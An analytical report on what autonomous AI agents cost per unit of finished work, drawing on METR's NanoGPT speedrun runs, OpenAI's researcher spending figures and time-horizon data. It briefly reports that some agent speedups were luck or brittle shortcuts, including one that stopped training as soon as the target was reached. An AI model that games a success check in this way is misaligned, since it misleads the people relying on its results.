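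### Six agents on the same problem

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, once each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. A 1% speedup therefore meant saving less than a second. The agents could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 chips.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in these re-runs, and their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at the top.

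Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both made real improvements. Opus 4.8 gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which let the model being trained reach its target about 60 steps earlier. GPT-5.5 measured where each step spent its time and rewrote the code that loads the data. The speedrun's maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch, but would have rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. METR estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup and half of GPT-5.5's 1% speedup were good enough to accept. At METR's rate, people would have charged roughly $2,250 for the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's work and $1,250 for that of GPT-5.5's.

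The horizons depend heavily on what a 1% gain costs a person:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows the shape of each agent's curve, because dividing a horizon by the human cost per 1% gives the agent's speedup at that budget. Opus 4.8 had gained about 0.12% after $120 and 1.32% after $3,300, but only 1.44% by the end of its curve. GPT-5.5 went from 0.92% at $2,300 to 0.94% at $9,400, so its last $7,000 or so added only 0.02 percentage points.

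### Tokens were the smaller part

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. In such a run costing $10,000, tokens would have cost $1,000 to $3,000, so halving their price would have lowered the total by only 5% to 15%. In the coding runs priced earlier, tokens made up nearly all of the cost.

METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful because it gave the agents 32 chips around the clock, and the agents kept them running. The two human contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, or around $300 per record, and usually tested ideas on a single chip. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute." METR ignored these costs when pricing human work because they were so small.

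A cheaper agent would hardly have had a longer horizon, though. Opus 4.8 leveled off at about 1.44%, which a person could match for $3,600. Its horizon was already $3,300 and could not have exceeded $3,600 even if tokens and chips had been free. The expenditure horizon therefore mostly measures how far an agent can get, and a fall in the price of inference would barely change it. Such a fall would show up in the cost saving, because a cheaper agent reaches the same plateau for less money.

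METR lists further reasons for caution. The starting record already contained some AI-found improvements, which should make further ones harder for agents to find. The developers may have trained their models on this problem, which would make the results unrepresentative of other research. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 proposed changes that it recognized as later records, so METR did not count those runs as evidence. The task also favors agents because NanoGPT is a tiny model, the goal is clear and tests are quick.

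### Newer models and mixed teams

Stronger models have come out since METR's runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares how much of the gap to the human record 18 models closed in 153 autonomous runs of a related contest, the optimizer speedrun. In their best runs, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 closed 54% and Fable 5 closed 82%.

The ranking partly reflects how long each model ran, which varied from about one day for GPT-5.5 to almost nine for Fable 5. But Fable 5 was also far ahead at equal times. Its score after 24 hours corresponds to about 41% of the gap, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8. Running it nearly nine times as long doubled its progress. Those returns are diminishing, but they are much better than the returns at the nearly flat ends of METR's two best curves. Prime Intellect plots progress against time and tokens rather than dollars,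 so its results don't give an expenditure horizon. But they do suggest that METR's figure of about $3,000 is out of date as a limit on what agents can do.

Most companies can have people and agents work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

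At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours of researcher time saved are worth $540. Fable 5 was therefore the better buy for this task if its tokens and experiments cost less than $540 more than those of Opus 4.6. A model can be much more expensive per token and still lower the cost of the result, because the person's time is the larger expense.

For work that depends on judgment, even cost per unit of improvement can be hard to define. METR's November update described a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. No finite cost per useful design can be calculated from that test, however cheap each attempt was. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.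 Such drafts may still save an employee time, but the employer has to count the hours spent repairing them.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The most detailed public figures on agents in everyday research come from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which draws on a later OpenAI publication. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the top researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

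A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median bill at list prices is twice the $1,200 that the researcher in METR's NanoGPT calculation earns in an eight-hour day at $150 an hour.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents finished the work that researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
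|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an attempt had cost the same in both months, the cost per completed task would have halved for the shorter tasks and fallen by 63% for the longer ones. But OpenAI did not publish the cost of an attempt, and the tasks differed between the two months. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Udinmwen reports that the rate also varies widely by type of work: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

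The cost per completed task cannot be calculated from the spending and success figures because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts. If $2,400 paid for ten attempts at three-hour tasks, each completed task cost about $520, which is more than the $450 a person would earn for the same work at $150 an hour. If it paid for a hundred attempts, each completed task cost $52.

The calculation also leaves out human help. In its September report, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

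Agent running time can't substitute for a count of completed tasks. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 per researcher in October, counting eight hours as a workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures activity, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent stuck in a loop adds as much running time as one making progress.

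The median bill quadrupled while average running time rose by a factor of 1.8. Comparing a median with an average is imprecise, but the figures suggest that an hour of agent work became more expensive at list prices. A change of model could explain the increase even if the work stayed the same. In the long command-line benchmark by Li and colleagues, an attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost almost six times as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

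### Is the spending worth it?

In a hypothetical question, OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of headcount. A team of ten would lose four people, and the other six would use agents. At $2,400 each, the six would use $14,400 of inference a day at list prices, or $3,600 for each colleague given up. The trade pays only if a researcher costs the company at least that much, or roughly $900,000 a year. That may be realistic for a leading AI lab, but it is far more than most employers pay.

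Other workers report smaller benefits. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, and METR saw reasons to doubt gains that large. For a worker who is paid $1,200 a day and would produce $1,200 of value a day without AI, the extra output is worth $480 to $1,200 a day. That would justify August's $600 across most of the range, but not October's $2,400. But the survey predates most of the growth in OpenAI's spending, and better agents may now add more value.

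Evidence on AI-assisted research at Anthropic covers output but not the cost of the assistance, so it can't give a price per unit of progress. The Rundown AI reports that, by the company's own measure, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged AI assistance the likely main cause.

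Each of these sources records either spending or output in detail, but not both. To measure the cost of finished work, a company would have to log the tokens and human time spent on every delegated task, and whether anyone used the result.

### Why a bill can grow while work gets cheaper

The total bill for AI work is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. A lower price makes more tasks worth doing, so the bill can grow quickly even while the cost per task falls. A fast-growing bill is still often taken as a sign that AI work is becoming more expensive.

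A software company might have 100 bugs worth $100 each to fix, 1,000 worth $20 each and 10,000 worth $3 each. It would pay an agent only for repairs worth more than they cost.

| Cost per repair | Repairs made | Total bill | Value of the repairs | Value minus bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $10 | 1,100 | $11,000 | $30,000 | $19,000 |
| $2 | 11,100 | $22,200 | $60,000 | $37,800 |

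The cost per repair falls by 96%, but the total bill more than quadruples. The company is still better off. In general, the bill rises whenever the number of jobs grows by a larger factor than the cost per job falls.

The same example shows how easily the benefit can be exaggerated. The 11,100 repairs are worth only $60,000 in total, but the company might report savings of over half a million dollars because they would have cost $555,000 at the old price. It would never have bought most of them at that price. METR makes this distinction in its work on task substitution, separating AI's effects on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value produced. These effects can differ greatly once people change what they work on.

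OpenAI reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried roughly twice as many kinds of task. The company also argues that better models let businesses fix processes that once took too much specialist time. OpenAI earns more as use grows, so it has an interest in presenting that growth as valuable, and message counts don't show whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

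Price data at least allow a rough estimate of how much work a bill covers. If the cost of a given job fell 13-fold a year, the fastest rate that seems well supported for short questions, it would fall by about 19% a month. A bill that doubled in a month would then cover about 2.5 times as much of the same work. If the user had instead moved to a model that costs twice as much per job, the doubled bill would cover the same amount of work as before. The total bill alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

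### Subscriptions, discounts and losses

OpenAI's $2,400 is also an estimate that values its researchers' tokens at the API price, which no one paid. Generating those tokens uses computing capacity. If OpenAI could have sold that capacity to customers, the API price is a fair measure of the cost, but if the chips would otherwise have been idle, the figure should be closer to the cost of the electricity.

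In Anthropic's accounts, quarterly revenue has ranged from under 0.7 to 2.08 times compute costs, which gives a sense of how far price and cost can diverge. If the same ratios applied to OpenAI's internal use, $2,400 of tokens would correspond to about $1,150 to more than $3,400 of computing. This range is only illustrative, because the ratios are rough and come from another company.

For ordinary users with a monthly subscription, additional tasks cost nothing until they reach the plan's limit, so the price per task depends on how many they complete. A developer who pays $200 a month pays $2 per task if they complete 100 tasks and 20 cents if they complete 1,000, even if the tokens are worth $2 per task in both cases.

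Whether a provider makes money on subscriptions depends on its mix of light and heavy users. In the TraceLab records of coding sessions, the median session cost 61 cents at list prices and the mean was $9.70. A $200 plan would cover about 330 sessions at the median cost, but only about 20 at the mean. Light users therefore pay for part of what heavy users consume, and if there are too few light users, the provider has to raise the price, tighten the limits or accept a loss. Users with free access pay nothing, and advertising pays for their tokens.

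Discounts can distort the trend in prices even more than the price level. Suppose the cost of serving a task falls fivefold a year, or about 2.2-fold in six months. If the provider withdraws a 50% launch discount in that time, the customer's price falls by only 11%, equivalent to a 1.25-fold decline over a year. If the provider introduces the discount instead, the same fall in serving cost comes with a 4.5-fold fall in price, equivalent to 20-fold over a year.

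For a customer deciding what to buy, the relevant cost is what they pay per task, after discounts and with any subscription fee divided among the tasks it covered. That price can change suddenly. For example, a developer who pays 20 cents per task on a flat plan would pay $2 if the provider switched to charging by the token, even if the model and the work stayed the same. A customer who builds a business around the lower price risks the provider withdrawing it.

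## What time-horizon data can show about cost

Ord and Woodruff disagree about the hourly cost of frontier agents, but both used METR's measurements. METR collects them to find out what agents can do, so anyone studying cost has to reconstruct most of it from incomplete records.

### What the records leave out

METR publishes a file that lists each run's model, task, task length in human time, success or failure, and usually total number of tokens. The data also includes the cost of having a person do each task. But Woodruff had exact inference costs for only a few tasks and had to fill several gaps. The error sizes below come from the earlier examples at Fable 5.2's prices, except for the scaffold figure.

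| Missing from the records | Woodruff's substitute | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Split between input and output tokens | Assume half of each | About threefold |
| Share of tokens read from the cache | Charge them like other tokens | A further 9- to 14-fold |
| Prices of two older models | Use the successor's price | Unknown |
| Token counts for some GPT-4 and o1-preview runs | Drop the runs | Unknown |
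| Results from one scaffold for all models | None | 1.03- to 3.2-fold in Liu and Han's tests |

Even an exact token total doesn't determine the cost, because cache reads, new input and output have different prices. Suppose a record shows one million tokens from a model with Fable 5.2's prices. The bill is 99 cents if 95% are cache reads, 4% are new input and 1% is output, but $8.10 if the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. Using Woodruff's average price, the estimate is $24 in both cases.

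The size of the error also depends on how long the run is and how much the model reasons. Both have changed as models improved, so the error can distort the trend.

*Autonomy frontier tracker*, a dashboard built on METR's run file, shows tokens per successful hour of human-length work instead of prices. This measures efficiency rather than cost, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as one from another. According to the dashboard, METR's headline horizons can also appear before the run records, so analysts may have to wait to price the newest models.

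### How token use grows with task length

The records are more useful for a narrower question, which is how many more tokens a longer task needs. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The results fit a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

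If *k* is 1.0, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, so tokens per human hour stay constant. If *k* is 0.7, it needs five times the tokens, so tokens per human hour halve. This fits Woodruff's finding that, relative to human pay, successful long runs cost no more than short ones.

If the number of steps grew in proportion to human hours, the earlier calculation for reread tokens would give a *k* of nearly 2 on long runs. So if METR's totals include reread tokens, either the number of steps grows much more slowly than human hours, or the cheapest runs keep their context short.

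AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise far more steeply than the fitted law, under which a 40-hour task needs only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, even with *k* at 1.0.

The fit is biased in both directions. It covers only solved tasks, and a token limit removes the most expensive successes on long tasks, which makes the curve look flatter. Short tasks have more successful runs, which lowers their minimum cost and makes the curve look steeper. Each point is the best result from any of 20 models in METR's data, released between March 2023 and December 2025, so the curve doesn't show how one model's costs grow.

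### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

Calculating a cost per human hour also requires accurate human times, which are scarcest for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the 228 tasks METR used in early 2026, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 have estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the whole set rely on an expert's estimate rather than a measured time.

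METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) measures the error in task lengths. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four successful timings reduces the factor to about 1.7.

Suppose an agent solves a task for $30, and an expert estimates that the task would take a human 16 hours. By that estimate, the agent costs $1.88 per human hour. If the task would really take 4 hours, the cost is $7.50 per human hour, and if it would take 64 hours, the cost is 47 cents.

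The time estimates for the longest tasks are also probably too high on average, because a task can end up among the longest when someone overestimates it. This makes long work look cheaper per hour than it is.

### What a $30 run costs per hour

Cost estimates based on time horizons become less precise when a model nears the end of the task set. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If a run at the horizon cost $30 (an invented figure), the hourly cost would be $2.50, but the interval would allow anything from $0.45 to about $5.70.

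All of those figures are far below a programmer's wage of $50 an hour, so the data would be enough to show that the agent was cheaper than a person, but not whether Opus 4.6 cost more per hour than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. At $15 per run, its hourly cost would be $2.81, with a range of $1.23 to $5.29. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest, because the two models attempted the same tasks and their estimates share some of the error.

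The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model failed too few of the longest tasks to establish an upper limit. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure presumably predates March, when METR corrected a fitting mistake and so lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

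METR also tried other reasonable ways to analyze the same results. The last column applies them to the $30 run.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min | $2.50 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | $3.33 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | $3.93 |
| Tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | $4.18 |
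| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | $5.63 |

In the second row, giving a model extra successes surprisingly shortens its horizon. Removing a few failures on very easy tasks makes the logistic curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Every alternative in the table raises the hourly cost. The adjustment for task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would leave their hourly cost almost unchanged while raising that of the newest models, by 57% for Opus 4.6. A cost trend that looks flat without the adjustment could therefore be rising modestly. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%.

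Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR's human times leave these attempts out, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. That would lower hourly costs by 22% to 32%, but the trend would change little because the effect is similar across models.

Keeping the $30 fixed is a simplification, because a shorter horizon would mean a shorter and probably cheaper task. Woodruff avoids this by pricing actual tasks near each model's horizon, but uncertainty about the horizon then affects which tasks to price. For a 12-hour horizon, Woodruff's band covers tasks of about 9.5 to 15.5 hours. For a 5.3-hour horizon it covers 4.2 to 6.8 hours, and for a 66-hour horizon it starts at 52 hours, where METR had no tasks.

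### A trend from a dozen models

A trend over many models could average out some of these errors, but METR's updated data from January 2026 covered only 14 models. Suppose companies release 12 models at even intervals over two years, and estimates of their hourly cost are typically off by a factor of two. Even if the true hourly cost never changed, a fitted line could show it halving or doubling every year. If the estimates were typically off by a factor of four, the line could show a fourfold yearly rise or fall.

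This calculation assumes the models' errors are independent. But changes in METR's methods can produce errors that correlate with release date, and adding more models would not remove them. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, and its token budgets have ranged from 8 to 32 million per attempt in the comparisons described earlier. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models in one scaffold but modified it for o1 and o1-preview. Those two are also among the models with unusually high costs in Woodruff's analysis. The data can't separate the effect of the model from that of the setup.

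The January update shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53, and moved to new software for running the tests. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. If spending per run stayed the same, GPT-5's hourly cost would fall by 36% and GPT-4's would more than double. The ratio between the two costs would change 3.7-fold without any change in either model.

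The doubling time for models released since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. If the cost of a frontier task had grown 12-fold a year, the hourly cost would have risen by 18% a year under the old doubling time and fallen by 31% a year under the new one.

Token budgets have a similar effect. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models from the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. An evaluator with a small budget would measure slower progress and, if spending grew at the same rate, a worse trend in hourly cost.

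The same proportional increase in horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model whose horizon grew from 4 minutes to 15 may therefore have improved only slightly, yet its hourly cost would drop by almost half even if its spending per task doubled. The early part of a cost trend, when horizons were only minutes long, is especially hard to interpret for this reason.

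The growth of time horizons is better established than any of these cost trends. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but would not change how fast they grow. The reanalysis could not rule out one bias, which is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look too short, and newer models would seem more expensive per hour than they are.

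### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein says the organization focuses on software because it is relevant to the risks METR studies, AI developers concentrate on it, and a program can check the results. Ordinary work often can't be checked by a program. Lee adds that it tends to depend on other tasks and people, and that its goals can change along the way.

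METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A lower success rate raises the cost of each completed task, and extra spending may not help much on such tasks. In AISI's tests, larger budgets helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget.

Trends from software may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. METR's data therefore probably understates what agents cost outside software.

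For projects lasting weeks, the cost of one long run may be the wrong measure. Cotra points out that people usually split such projects into parts and share them out, and that agents could do the same. The total cost would then be the cost of the parts plus the cost of coordinating them. Coordination could be a large share, since Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

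### The November 2026 update

METR's November 20 update addresses the shortage of long tasks by adding much longer ones. It also adds more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty, timing people and diagnosing problems with the horizons.

Hourly cost depends on both spending and human hours, and the update improves only the data on human hours. None of its main sections is about cost. Without spending records, a longer horizon can't show whether hourly cost rose or fell. The added length also relies partly on estimates of human time, so a cost per hour based on the new tasks could contain the same errors as before. The open-ended tasks are even less useful for measuring cost because many have no clear pass mark.

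### Data that would settle the trend

The easiest improvement would be to log the full cost of each run. Providers' software already reports how many tokens were new input, cached input and output, so an evaluator only has to save these counts and that day's prices. The log should also include subagents, failed runs and any computing time for experiments. An analyst could later use the separate token counts to recalculate the cost at different prices.

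Each model should run in the same simple scaffold, so that differences in cost come from the model. A second set of runs in the best scaffold for each model would show what a careful customer would pay. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, along with a fixed token limit, which understate what models can do but keep their results comparable.

Evaluators also need to run each model separately at several budgets, telling the agent how much it can spend, instead of cutting off one long run at different points. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has called for benchmarks to report scaling curves, which show how results improve with more computation, instead of single scores. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same. For questions about cost, the horizontal axis of these curves should be in dollars.

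The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues is the closest template for such a dataset. It compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same scaffold, prompts and token budgets, and each ran every task five times in each of two feedback conditions. But the curves count all tokens equally, and the results at lower budgets come from the same long runs as the results at higher budgets.

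Evaluators should rerun old tasks on new models, including small ones. If a task cost $30 last year and costs $6 this year, its cost has fallen by 80%. Errors in estimating how long a person needs for the task, whether 4 hours or 64, don't affect that comparison. METR's data allows few such comparisons because METR concentrates on models near the frontier. When it changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators should therefore log each model's costs properly while it is still on sale.

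Measuring hourly cost on very long tasks would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that long would cost $480,000, even if everyone succeeded. Running eight models on those tasks, five times at each of four budgets, would take 3,200 runs and cost $320,000 if the average run cost $100.

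Better data could be worth paying for. If it reduced the typical error in each model's hourly cost from a factor of two to 20%, the same 12 models over two years would be enough to estimate the yearly trend to within about 20%.
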